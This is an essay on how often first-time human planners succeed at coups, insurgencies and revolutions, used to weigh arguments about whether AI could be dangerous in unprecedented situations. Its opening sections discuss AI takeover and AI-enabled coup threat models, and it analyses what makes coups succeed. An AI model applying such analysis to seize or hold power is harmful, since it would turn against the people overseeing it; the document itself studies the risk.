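# Human success rates in unprecedented high-stakes ventures and what they imply for dangerous AI

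## The argument about AI and unprecedented situations

Some sceptics hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could not be dangerous in war, politics or frontier science, because those fields offer too few past cases to learn from. Others reply that human planners also have few past cases, yet some of them succeed. Officers who have never overthrown a government try to overthrow one, physicists try to build a weapon that nobody has built, and founders who have never run a company start one. Political scientists, historians and economists have counted how often such ventures succeed, and their counts bear on this dispute.

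### The sceptical argument

The argument concerns deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. It runs like this:

1. Deep learning needs a great many examples of a task before a system does that task well.
2. Coups, wars and frontier science supply few examples, and each one differs from the last in ways that matter.
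3. So a system that comes out of deep learning would fail at coups, wars and frontier science.
4. An AI could endanger humanity only by succeeding in such fields, so deep learning will not produce a dangerous AI.

The premise about scarce examples has the most scholarly support in the case of war. Jon Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI works because companies have plentiful data, settled rules and clear goals, and that war offers roughly the opposite. AI needs many opportunities for training, but wars are rare and differ in ways that make them hard to compare. Lindsay finds war a bad fit for nearly all of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks that suit machine learning, such as large sets of matched inputs and outputs, clear feedback, and a process that does not change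 quickly. He grants only that armies tolerate error better than one might think. He made much the same case earlier with Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), which argues that good data and clear judgment become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, and that war may supply neither. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* also describes reliable military data as sparse.

Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software that had to work on its first use. The designers could not know the flight characteristics of enemy warheads and decoys before a battle, the enemy could change them, and no test could reproduce the real thing. Parnas added that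 ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field (he mentions programmers whom the Navy flew out to ships by helicopter), and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. So his objection was partly about scarce precedent and partly about having no chance to correct mistakes, and a venture can have either problem without the other.

Lindsay's conclusion is also much narrower than the sceptic's. He asks whether armies can delegate decisions to machines, and expects they can where problems are stable and institutions are strong. He does not ask whether an AI could seize power on its own, and in 2023 he set aside artificial general intelligence as science fiction. Concluding from his premises that AI is not dangerous would therefore require a further argument.

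### Sample efficiency

The premise about deep learning rests on a real difference between people and machines in sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Language gives the clearest comparison. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train language models on trillions. Even one trillion words is 25,000 times what a child at the top of that range has heard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports a gap of a similar order of magnitude.

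The comparison is rough, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats it as illustrative only, because children learn from sights, touch and conversation as well as words, while a language model gets written text. But Frank also found a difference beyond the quantity of words. He fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children in three languages, with an exponent that measures how the value of a unit of experience changes with age. An exponent of 1 would mean that an hour of talk counts the same at any age. The estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo. Frank then trained small language models on 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and their exponent stayed close to 1. His evidence is a statistical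 fit to parents' reports, so it does not show why children speed up. One possible reason is that they use what they already know to learn the next thing.

That candidate explanation suggests a weakness in the sceptical argument. Deep learning needs many examples, but they may not need to be examples of the task itself. A preschooler needs few examples of "ibex" because she has had a great many examples of other words. If a machine can learn in a similar way, a shortage of coups in its training data is much less of a handicap than it looks, since the data may be full of negotiations, betrayals, logistics and biographies of generals.

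Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, imagines in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* a company that trains one model on software, novels, games, forecasting and much else. She assumes, without trying to prove it, that the model gains a broad understanding of the world which it can apply to novel problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt this in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, where he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, yet has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever does not think the gap is permanent. He takes the human case as proof that better learning is possible,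 and says he has ideas about how to achieve it that he cannot discuss. Experiments can test how well present systems apply their skills to unfamiliar tasks.

### The reply from human planners

The sceptic's premise about scarce examples also applies to people. A colonel who plots a coup has usually never carried one out, and a general staff at the start of a war has often never fought that enemy with those weapons. Some of them succeed anyway, so a scarcity of examples alone does not show that an AI would fail.

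A sceptic can answer that people can rely on something machines lack, and the obvious candidate is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People may have inherited part of this ability. Sutskever thinks there is a strong case that evolution equipped us for seeing and moving, but a weak one for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People have been reading rivals and deciding whom to trust for long enough that evolution may well have helped with political judgment too. If so, the human record in coups is weaker evidence about machines than the human record in engineering. I think the crux is what first-timers rely on when they have no precedent, and whether an AI could come to have it.

 

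The word "unprecedented" covers two situations. A venture is new to the actor when this person or group has never done it, though others have. An army officer planning his first coup, for example, can study how earlier plotters seized the radio station and who betrayed them, and so can an AI that has read the same histories. A venture is new to the world when nobody has ever done it, as when the scientists of the Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb. They had no earlier bomb to study, so they had to work from theory and from tests of the parts. The sceptical argument is strongest for ventures that are new to the world. For ventures that are new only to the actor, a sceptic has to explain why a written record that helps people would not help a machine.

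### How to count successes

An attempt is a venture that someone has openly launched, not one that the planners dropped. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of recorded attempts, under a stated definition of success. The definition can change the figure a good deal. Suppose plotters launch ten coups, three install a new government, and two of those governments last a year. The success rate is 30% if success means installing a new government, but 20% if it means holding power for a year.

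A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is about which reference class to use. No person, firm or state has ever ruled the whole world, so the base rate for "bids to rule the world" is zero. The rate for "small groups that tried to seize a state from within" is above zero, and neither choice of class is plainly wrong.

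### Matching or exceeding

Even if the reply is right that first-timers sometimes succeed, it is still unclear how good an AI would have to be at unprecedented tasks to be dangerous. On the matching view, being as good as human planners could be enough, while on the exceeding view the AI would have to adapt much better than they do.

Patel comes close to the matching view in his conversation with Sutskever. He argues that a system that learned only as well as a person would still be extremely powerful if its copies could pool what each of them learned, which people cannot do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is partly similar. It describes leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone, and so no longer need to win over human supporters. These leaders gain obedience more than skill at improvising. But Forethought also considers AI that is more broadly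 capable than humans, and lists exclusive access to superhuman capabilities among the dangers, so it does not fit wholly in either camp. The standard case for worry, which Grace (2022) sets out and then criticises in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also falls between the two, because it concerns systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human".

Others, including some of the most worried writers, base their arguments on much more capable AI. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, attributes the danger to the likelihood that progress will continue past the human level, to systems that substantially surpass people in every capacity, including military ones. Cotra imagines a model that could subdue all of humanity if it were inclined to. Neither argument implies that a weaker AI would be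 safe, as the exceeding view claims. Sceptics of takeover do make that claim, because they think an AI would face the combined resistance of humanity's best specialists, and probably of other AIs too. The main disagreement between the two views is whether large numbers of copies or repeated attempts could make up for merely human skill.

### Two meanings of danger

"Dangerous" is ambiguous too. It can mean that an AI, or a group of people using one, takes lasting control of a state or the world. Cotra defines takeover this way, as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. "Dangerous" can also mean mass harm, in which very many people die whether or not anyone ends up in charge.

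Lasting control may be harder to achieve than mass harm. It takes a run of successes, because whoever seizes power then has to keep it against people who have had time to organise. An AI would also need electricity, chips and repairs, so it could not simply wreck the human economy unless it had something to replace it. An uprising that fails after a month can still kill millions, and someone who releases a pathogen need not govern the survivors. A low human success rate at seizing power is therefore some reassurance about control but little about mass harm, and a rate that counts every failed attempt as harmless would mislead.

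### Six kinds of human evidence

Six bodies of human evidence bear on these questions, and each of them can test something that the others cannot.

Coups are the closest match to what Cotra and Forethought describe, because a small group inside a system turns on those in charge. Coups are also public, so researchers have been able to count those since 1950 and we can calculate a base rate, even though the plotters have usually never attempted one before. In revolutions and insurgencies, a weaker outsider fights a state over years. These cases can show whether a group that starts out badly prepared can learn enough along the way to win, an opportunity the builders of Parnas's missile shield would never have had.

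In the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century, small expeditions entered societies they barely understood. These conquests are the usual precedent for a small force defeating a far larger one, and they are useful for judging how much the attackers owed to planning and how much to local allies, disease or luck. Lindsay calls Cortés's campaign an exceptional outlier, which is a fair warning because people remember the expeditions that won.

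Lindsay applies the sceptic's premise to war, and the opening campaigns of wars test it on human beings. General staffs have money, maps and years to prepare, but the last war may be a poor guide to the next one, so their record shows how much preparation helps when there is little direct precedent. The first atomic bombs and the first rockets were new to the world. The laws of nature do not change on the day, as an enemy's tactics can, so these programmes show more clearly how far theory and component testing can substitute for experience with the whole system.

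First-time company founders face much lower stakes than conquerors or bomb-builders, but there are many more of them, so researchers can estimate what experience adds by comparing them with people who have founded companies before. There are too few conquerors and bomb-builders to make the same comparison.

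## Coups d'état since 1950

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside a state to remove its ruler illegally. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled the list of coup attempts that many later researchers start from, and about half of those attempts succeeded. That is a high rate for people who have mostly never attempted a coup before. But the rate depends on a generous definition of success and averages over plotters whose chances differed enormously.

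### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. This excludes a revolt by police officers in Nepal over poor food rations, because they never challenged the prime minister, and the fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, because a foreign army drove him out. It includes the Iranian coup of 1953, which would probably not have happened without the CIA, because Iranians carried it out. Plots and rumours are excluded, partly because governments have a motive to invent them.

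Coup plotters can be civilians. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to take over in 1962 and failed because he could not win support across the army. A list restricted to military plotters would omit him. Powell and Thyne think such lists would overrepresent successes, because coups started by civilians often fail when the army declines to join.

The dataset merges 14 earlier ones, which together listed 2,141 possible coups. Cases on which the sources disagreed were checked for further evidence. About 800 were excluded, including 171 with no sign that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had made an open move, and 153 that were really fighting by rebels. The final list has 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

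Success here means that the plotters seized power and held it for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne took this threshold from earlier scholars and call it "somewhat arbitrary". They also considered a definition by the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, for whom a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the plotters' own choosing. Researchers can check whether plotters held power for a week, but O'Kane's definition requires them to know what the plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running.

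The seven-day threshold is also very short. According to their codebook, Powell and Thyne's list gives only the place, date, source and outcome of each attempt, so working out a one-year success rate would mean tracing what happened to each new ruler. That rate could not be higher than the seven-day rate, because anyone who lasts a year has also lasted a week, and some successes would certainly become failures. Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, for example, took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, and other officers removed him that September. A one-year test would also count the June 1979 coup in Ghana as a failure, although Jerry Rawlings and the other young officers behind it chose to make way for an elected government that September. The seven-day rate of one half is an upper limit on how often plotters gain lasting control, and the true figure may be a good deal lower.

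### The counts and where they disagree

The proportion is nearly the same in later editions of the list. The edition that runs to 2023 has 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9%. Since then soldiers have taken power in Madagascar (October 2025) and Guinea-Bissau (November 2025), and have tried and failed in Benin (December 2025). On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had come to power in a coup in 2023. The defence ministry then said it had regained control.

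Powell and Thyne have tentatively added the Niger attempt to their data, and they warn on their website that larger updates will bring substantial revisions, so any total for 2026 is provisional. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reported a mutiny, while allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to seize power. The event belongs on the list, as a failure, only if it was a coup attempt rather than just a mutiny.

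The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, the Center for Systemic Peace, and the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin each keep their own list of coups. The Center for Systemic Peace added cases after checking its list against Powell and Thyne's, according to its *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015). In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) compared the totals from these four lists and Powell and Thyne's with those from their own, which covers only military coups and requires plotters to hold power for ten days. The success rates below are calculated from these totals.

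| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Cline Center | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |

The four lists that cover the same years contain 207 to 235 successes and 409 to 530 attempts. So researchers roughly agree on how many coups succeeded and disagree mostly about what to count as a failed one. This makes sense, since a change of leader is public, while it can be unclear whether a small clash within the military was a coup attempt. The lists also share cases (Albrecht and colleagues began with Powell and Thyne's), so six success rates near one half are much weaker evidence than six independent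 estimates would be.

The success rate in Powell and Thyne's data peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, declined until the turn of the century, and then jumped, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. Subtracting each edition's totals from the next gives about 8 of 18 for 2011 to 2017 and 10 of 16 for 2018 to 2023, though these figures are approximate because new editions also revise old entries. The samples are too small to establish a trend, since a fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about one time in eight. The rate also depends on the list used, because a researcher who is stricter about what counts as a failed attempt will find a higher rate in any period.

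The fall in the number of coup attempts is much clearer. Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, gives an average of nine a year during the Cold War and 3.7 a year in the three decades after it. He attributes part of the drop to the threat of international sanctions.

### Differences between countries

Success rates vary widely by country. In the data to 2023, Bolivia has the most attempts, 23, of which 11 succeeded. Argentina had 7 successes in 20 attempts, and Syria and Thailand each had 8 in 12. Nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded, while all 13 of Venezuela's failed.

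Luck alone could explain Haiti's nine successes in 13 attempts. If every attempt had an even chance, a country with 13 attempts would see nine or more succeed about 13% of the time. Venezuela's 13 straight failures would happen only about once in 8,000 cases, which is hard to attribute to luck even after accounting for the fact that we singled out Venezuela from some 90 other countries because its record was unusual. Something about Venezuela or its plotters made coups there much harder to win, so the world average would have badly overstated a planner's chances.

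### Coups as coordination games

The best-known recent theory of why some coups succeed comes from Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had mostly treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

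Suppose, for example, that a hundred officers each command a unit, the side with more units will win, and each officer cares above all about not ending up on the losing side. If each expects seventy of the others to join the plot, they all join and it succeeds. If each expects only thirty to join, nobody does and it fails. The officers' weapons, grievances and opinion of the government are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ. Singh's own model is a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would each rather match the other than get their way alone.

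Singh's evidence comes partly from Ghana, where he spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, they joined the side they thought more likely to win. This would also explain why most coups kill few people, which would be surprising if coups were battles. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports Singh's finding that officers are reluctant to sacrifice their subordinates' lives for a lost cause or to fire on fellow soldiers.

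The statistical evidence is thinner. Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, notes that this evidence rests on two correlations: higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, and the outcomes of a country's past coups predict the outcome of its next one. Both fit the theory, because officers will more readily believe that a general will win, or that a coup will work where one has worked before. But generals also command more troops, so the battle theory predicts the first correlation just as well.

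Orbach objects on historical grounds, arguing that Singh underrates ideology and civilians because his sample starts in 1950 and draws seven of its eight case studies from Ghana. When officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and once it was clear that he had survived, the plotters could not credibly claim wide support. In Japan in February 1936, a group of junior officers had a real chance of winning over their undecided superiors until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters announced their victory on national television but lost, in part because civilians turned out against them and the president could still address the country.

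I think these cases are consistent with the idea that coups are coordination games, because an emperor's order is a very strong signal of what everyone else will do. But they suggest that plotters cannot create expectations at will, since officers judge any claim of victory against what they already know about their country.

### Rank

Albrecht and colleagues compared coup attempts by elite officers, who already belong to the political leadership (defence ministers, chiefs of staff, members of a ruling junta), with attempts by combat officers, who do not. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286). The overall success rate of 48% is therefore far from the rate for either group.

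The distinction depends more on political position than on rank. Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, because the plotters were outsiders. His move against that general two years later counts as an elite coup because by then Nasser sat on the junta. Singh instead sorts plotters by rank into generals, middle-ranking officers who command the fighting units, and junior officers and enlisted men. He finds that the chance of success rises with the ringleader's rank.

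Position does not explain the whole gap. Senior officers are well placed to see when a government is about to fall, and can wait for that moment. Plotters who think their chances are poor often never launch a coup, which helps explain why the recorded success rate is near one half. Still, a gap as large as 47 points suggests that what a plotter already controls on the first day matters a lot. According to allAfrica, the soldiers who fought in Niger in August 2026 were junior officers and front-line troops, so their failure is consistent with the averages.

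### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The most famous coup attempt to go against the averages was the one against Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union. In August 1991 a group of senior officials removed him from power with the support of the top of the Soviet military. According to Orbach, they had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Soviet republic of Russia. On the plotters' rank alone, the coup should have been one of the most likely of the century to succeed. It collapsed after three days, so it counts as a failure under the seven-day rule, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

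In Singh's account, the plotters lost because they believed they were losing. Yeltsin's side convinced the public, the politicians and much of the army that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. Much of this was false, but the plotters came to doubt their own troops. They called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment because they were almost certain that the soldiers would not obey.

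The case supports the coordination theory over the battle theory, which predicts the wrong winner. It does not clearly refute the election theory. Yeltsin had won a popular vote for the Russian presidency only two months earlier, and perhaps officers expected others to refuse orders because they knew how unpopular the plotters were. The coordination theory may also be too easy to apply after the fact, since a historian can usually find evidence that people had come to expect the winning side to win. Testing it properly would require evidence of what officers expected before the outcome was known, which coups seldom leave.

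The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is consistent with the statistics. If insiders succeed about 76% of the time, roughly one in four of their attempts still fails, which comes to about 45 failures in Albrecht and colleagues' data. The case shows that plotters with great formal power can still badly misjudge how people will react. The Soviet plotters held many offices and commanded many troops, but they had never tested whether their orders would be obeyed in a crisis like this one.

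### Whether precedent helps

A successful coup raises the risk that a country will suffer further attempts, a pattern Singh calls the coup trap. The eight countries that saw attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were all among those with the most attempts since 1950, and six had seen at least one other attempt in the previous ten years. Sudan, one of the eight, had had sixteen since independence in 1956. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* suggests that one reason is that soldiers and some civilians come to see a coup as a reasonable way to settle a political crisis once one has apparently worked.

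The trap describes how often people attempt coups and leaves open whether they get better at them. Two reviewers of Singh's book describe his evidence on this differently. Sutton says that past successes make officers more confident that the next attempt will work, whereas the Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, takes him to say that a long history of coups makes them doubt it. The two readings are compatible if officers expect future attempts to go as past ones did, so that successes help later plotters and failures hurt them. Rabinowitz is still sceptical, because a respected new leader can easily blame earlier failures on their leaders' incompetence.

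If practice helped much, countries with many coup attempts should have higher success rates, because a smaller share of their attempts are first attempts. Eleven of the countries with the most attempts account for 154 of the 491, and 68 of those succeeded, or 44%. The rate in all other countries was 53%. Excluding Venezuela raises the eleven countries' rate to 48%, which closes about half of the gap. There is no sign that plotters do better in countries with a long history of coups. This is crude evidence, because governments that have survived several attempts also learn to protect themselves, which could cancel out what the plotters learn.

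The effect of an individual's experience is even harder to isolate. Assimi Goïta seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, but he was already vice-president the second time, and that success might be due to his stronger position rather than greater skill.

Examples from abroad seem to matter least. West African officers who had plotted coups told Singh that they knew about attempts in other countries but did not consider them relevant. They based their calculations on conditions at home, above all in their own army. Singh also cites a study that tested nearly 1.2 million statistical models and found no evidence that coups spread from one country to another. The officers may have misdescribed their own reasoning, but if their accounts are right, first-time plotters rely little on the general record of coups and heavily on what they know about particular colleagues, much of it from trust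 and long acquaintance.

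## Revolutions and insurgencies

Unlike coup plotters, who already have rank, troops and longtime colleagues inside the state, revolutionaries and insurgents mostly start outside it and have to find fighters, money and allies while the government hunts them. An insurgency is an armed campaign by such outsiders against a state. Revolution here means any campaign by outsiders, armed or peaceful, that brings down a government.

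These contests also last much longer than coups. The 89 insurgencies examined in *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a book from the American research institute RAND, had a median length of ten years. Insurgents who survive a mistake can try something else, whereas coup plotters who misjudge the army have often lost within a day.

### How often outsiders win

The best-known count, by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, lists 628 mass campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. Of these, 303 used organised armed force and 325 relied overwhelmingly on strikes, protests and other unarmed methods. Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if it brought about the overthrow or independence it wanted within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51%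 of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the violent ones won part of what they wanted.

Connable and Libicki counted only insurgencies. They began with a list of 127 by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, dropped some, added newer ones, and had RAND analysts judge how each had ended. Insurgents won if they overthrew the government, took territory out of its control or caused a comparable political upheaval. If the government survived by making concessions, the outcome was mixed. As of 2006, insurgents had won 26 of the 89 conflicts and governments 28, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were unfinished. The insurgents' success rate is 48% of the conflicts that one side clearly won, 36% of those that had ended, and 29% of all 89. The 48% figure is close to the success rate for coups only because it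 excludes mixed outcomes.

Terrorist groups do far worse. RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a summary of a book by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, covers 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended by then, 10% ended because they had won. Police and intelligence agencies broke up 40%, 43% reached a political settlement, and armies defeated the remaining 7%. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compares the stated aims of 28 groups on the US State Department's terrorism list with the outcomes. The groups achieved three of their 42 aims (7%), and the Lebanese group Hezbollah achieved two of those three.

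### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread in success rates comes from which groups each list includes. Fearon and Laitin included a conflict only if it had killed at least 1,000 people, so every group on their list had already lasted long enough to fight a substantial war. The RAND list of terrorist groups includes very small bands. Its groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25% of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. The rate for the big groups is close to Chenoweth's rate for violent campaigns, so success rates for large movements may differ less between lists than the overall rates do. But the lower figures are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to found an armed group, because a founder can't know whether it will reach 10,000 members.

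As with coups, the success rate depends on how success is defined. The political scientist Robert Pape found that six of eleven suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were followed by significant policy changes in the target state. Abrahms objects that Pape counted tactical gains, such as Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997, and ignored whether the groups got what they were fighting for. Abrahms's own sample consists of 28 groups that were all still active after 2001, so it leaves out any group that had already won outright and disbanded. He reasonably argues that using an official list stopped him from picking famous winners, but his 7% is probably somewhat too low as a rate for all terrorist groups.

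The gap between peaceful and violent campaigns is harder to interpret. Chenoweth argues that unarmed movements attract more people from more parts of society, and so have more ways to persuade soldiers, officials and business owners to stop cooperating with the government. Chenoweth also reports that their advantage survives statistical adjustment for the type of regime and its military strength. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data behind the original claim, made by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They found some misreported results, and the advantage did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical models. They conclude that there is no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective, but add that this is no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Their paper is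 recent and the dispute may continue, but it is mainly about whether nonviolence causes success. The raw success rates could still be right if, say, people choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak. The rate for peaceful campaigns could also be too high, since researchers can easily miss small ones that fail.

Both rates have fallen. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded, by Chenoweth's count. The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. Governments may have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves, whose average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. A planner who relied on the record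 up to 2000 would have badly overestimated the chance of success.

The opponent matters too. Connable and Libicki found that governments that were only nominally democratic won about 15% of the contests that ended in a clear victory for one side. That is one win in roughly seven contests, too few for a precise rate, but it raises the question of how much revolutions succeed through the revolutionaries' own efforts and how much through the government's collapse.

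### Cuba, 1953 to 1959

On 26 July 1953 Fidel Castro, a 26-year-old lawyer, led about 160 followers against two army barracks in his first attack on the government of Fulgencio Batista, who had taken power in a coup the year before. The larger barracks was Moncada, in Santiago de Cuba. The attackers planned to drive in wearing army uniforms during carnival, seize the weapons, and call by radio for a national uprising. But an army patrol ran into the convoy outside the gate, the shooting started too early, and some of the attackers got lost in the city. The attack failed within hours, and soldiers murdered dozens of prisoners afterwards. A court sentenced Castro to 15 years in prison, but Batista released him in an amnesty in 1955.

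The second plan came closer to a military operation. In Mexico, Castro recruited Alberto Bayo, a veteran of the Spanish Civil War, to train his men in guerrilla fighting. In late 1956, Castro sailed for Cuba with 81 others in an old yacht, the *Granma*. Allies under Frank País, a young schoolteacher, were to start an uprising in Santiago as the boat landed. The overloaded yacht arrived two days late, on 2 December, after the uprising had failed. Three days after the landing, the army surprised and scattered the expedition. Perhaps 20 men or fewer regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains.

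Castro's next operations were much less ambitious. His men attacked small, isolated posts, took the weapons and withdrew. Peasants gave them food and guides, and the movement's network in the cities sent recruits, money and supplies. In February 1957 Castro brought Herbert Matthews of *The New York Times* to his camp and led him to believe that the force was much larger than it was. Matthews's report told Cubans that Castro was alive, which Batista's government had denied. Contrary to legend, the movement still hoped to win with one decisive blow, and in April 1958 it called a general strike, which also failed.

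Batista then tried to finish the war. Connable and Libicki put the Cuban army at 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers that summer and Castro's full-time fighters at perhaps 300. By early July the rebels had won several well-publicised fights against demoralised army columns, and rival opposition groups signed a pact that placed them under Castro. Soldiers began to desert and defect in large numbers, and more deserted when Castro counter-attacked. Batista fled on 1 January 1959.

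Castro's rebels broke the Cuban army's will to fight without destroying it. Other pressures helped, above all the withdrawal of American support in March 1958. Connable and Libicki decline to say which cause mattered most. They describe a "negative bandwagon", in which neutral people and nervous supporters of a government rush to the other side as its defeat begins to look likely. That is close to Singh's account of coups, except that Castro needed two years of small victories to make people expect him to win, while a general can sometimes create that expectation in a day.

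The Cuban case also shows why we can't compare the success rates of insurgencies and coups directly. A list of campaigns counts the whole struggle as one success. If it counted each attempt separately, as coup lists do, it would show at least three failures (the barracks, the landing and its accompanying uprising, and the strike) before the victory. These failures were useful only because Castro survived them, thanks partly to an amnesty and partly to luck in December 1956.

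### Petrograd, October 1917

The Bolsheviks, the radical socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, did much less to bring down the old regime. Strikes, demonstrations and a mutiny in the Petrograd garrison forced the tsar to abdicate in March 1917, while Lenin was in Switzerland. A weak Provisional Government took over and had to share authority with the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers.

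The Bolsheviks missed their first chance to take power in July 1917. Armed soldiers and workers filled the streets under the party's slogans, but its leaders had no clear plan and the protest collapsed. The government arrested Leon Trotsky, who was about to join the party, and Lenin went into hiding. A conflict between their opponents then helped the party recover. In September General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital, and Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, feared a coup and turned to the soviets for help. Workers received weapons, many Bolsheviks came out of prison, and within weeks the party had a majority in the Petrograd soviet.

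In October the Bolsheviks did have a plan. Their central committee voted 10 to 2 for an uprising, and Trotsky used a committee of the soviet to take command of the garrison. When the government tried to close Bolshevik newspapers, Trotsky could present the uprising as defence of the soviet. On 24 and 25 October (6 and 7 November in the modern calendar) his forces occupied bridges, railway stations and the telephone exchange with little resistance. Most of the garrison, well over 100,000 soldiers, stood aside. Kerensky left the city to look for loyal troops and found only a few hundred Cossacks willing to march.

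The Bolsheviks' seizure of the capital depended heavily on the collapse of the Provisional Government. They had failed in the same city only months earlier, but by October their opponents had lost most of the army's loyalty by refusing to end the war. The Bolsheviks also had a command structure this time and a better pretext. But the government's collapse cannot explain why they won the civil war that followed. To keep power, they had to fight for several years, build an army of millions, and staff it with thousands of the tsar's former officers.

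### Damascus, December 2024

Syria's government looked much stronger than Kerensky's. Bashar al-Assad had answered peaceful protests in 2011 with military force, and by the end of 2016 his army, with Russian and Iranian help, had retaken Aleppo from rebels. In 2020, Chenoweth listed Syria among the regimes that had proved especially resilient, but warned that observers often think a regime is immovable until it falls.

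On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that governed much of the north-western province of Idlib, attacked with several allies. Its stated aim was only to stop government attacks on the rebel-held area. Within four days it held most of Aleppo. Hama fell on 5 December, and on 8 December rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia. The final campaign took 12 days, after more than 13 years of war.

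HTS had spent years bringing rival factions under one command, training officers and building up a drone force. But nobody seems to have expected Assad's army to collapse so fast, and these preparations alone cannot explain it. Assad's conscripts were badly paid, and many went home. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Hezbollah, which had supplied some of Assad's best infantry, had just suffered heavy losses in a war with Israel. As the northern rebels advanced, armed groups in the south also rose up, and some reached Damascus first.

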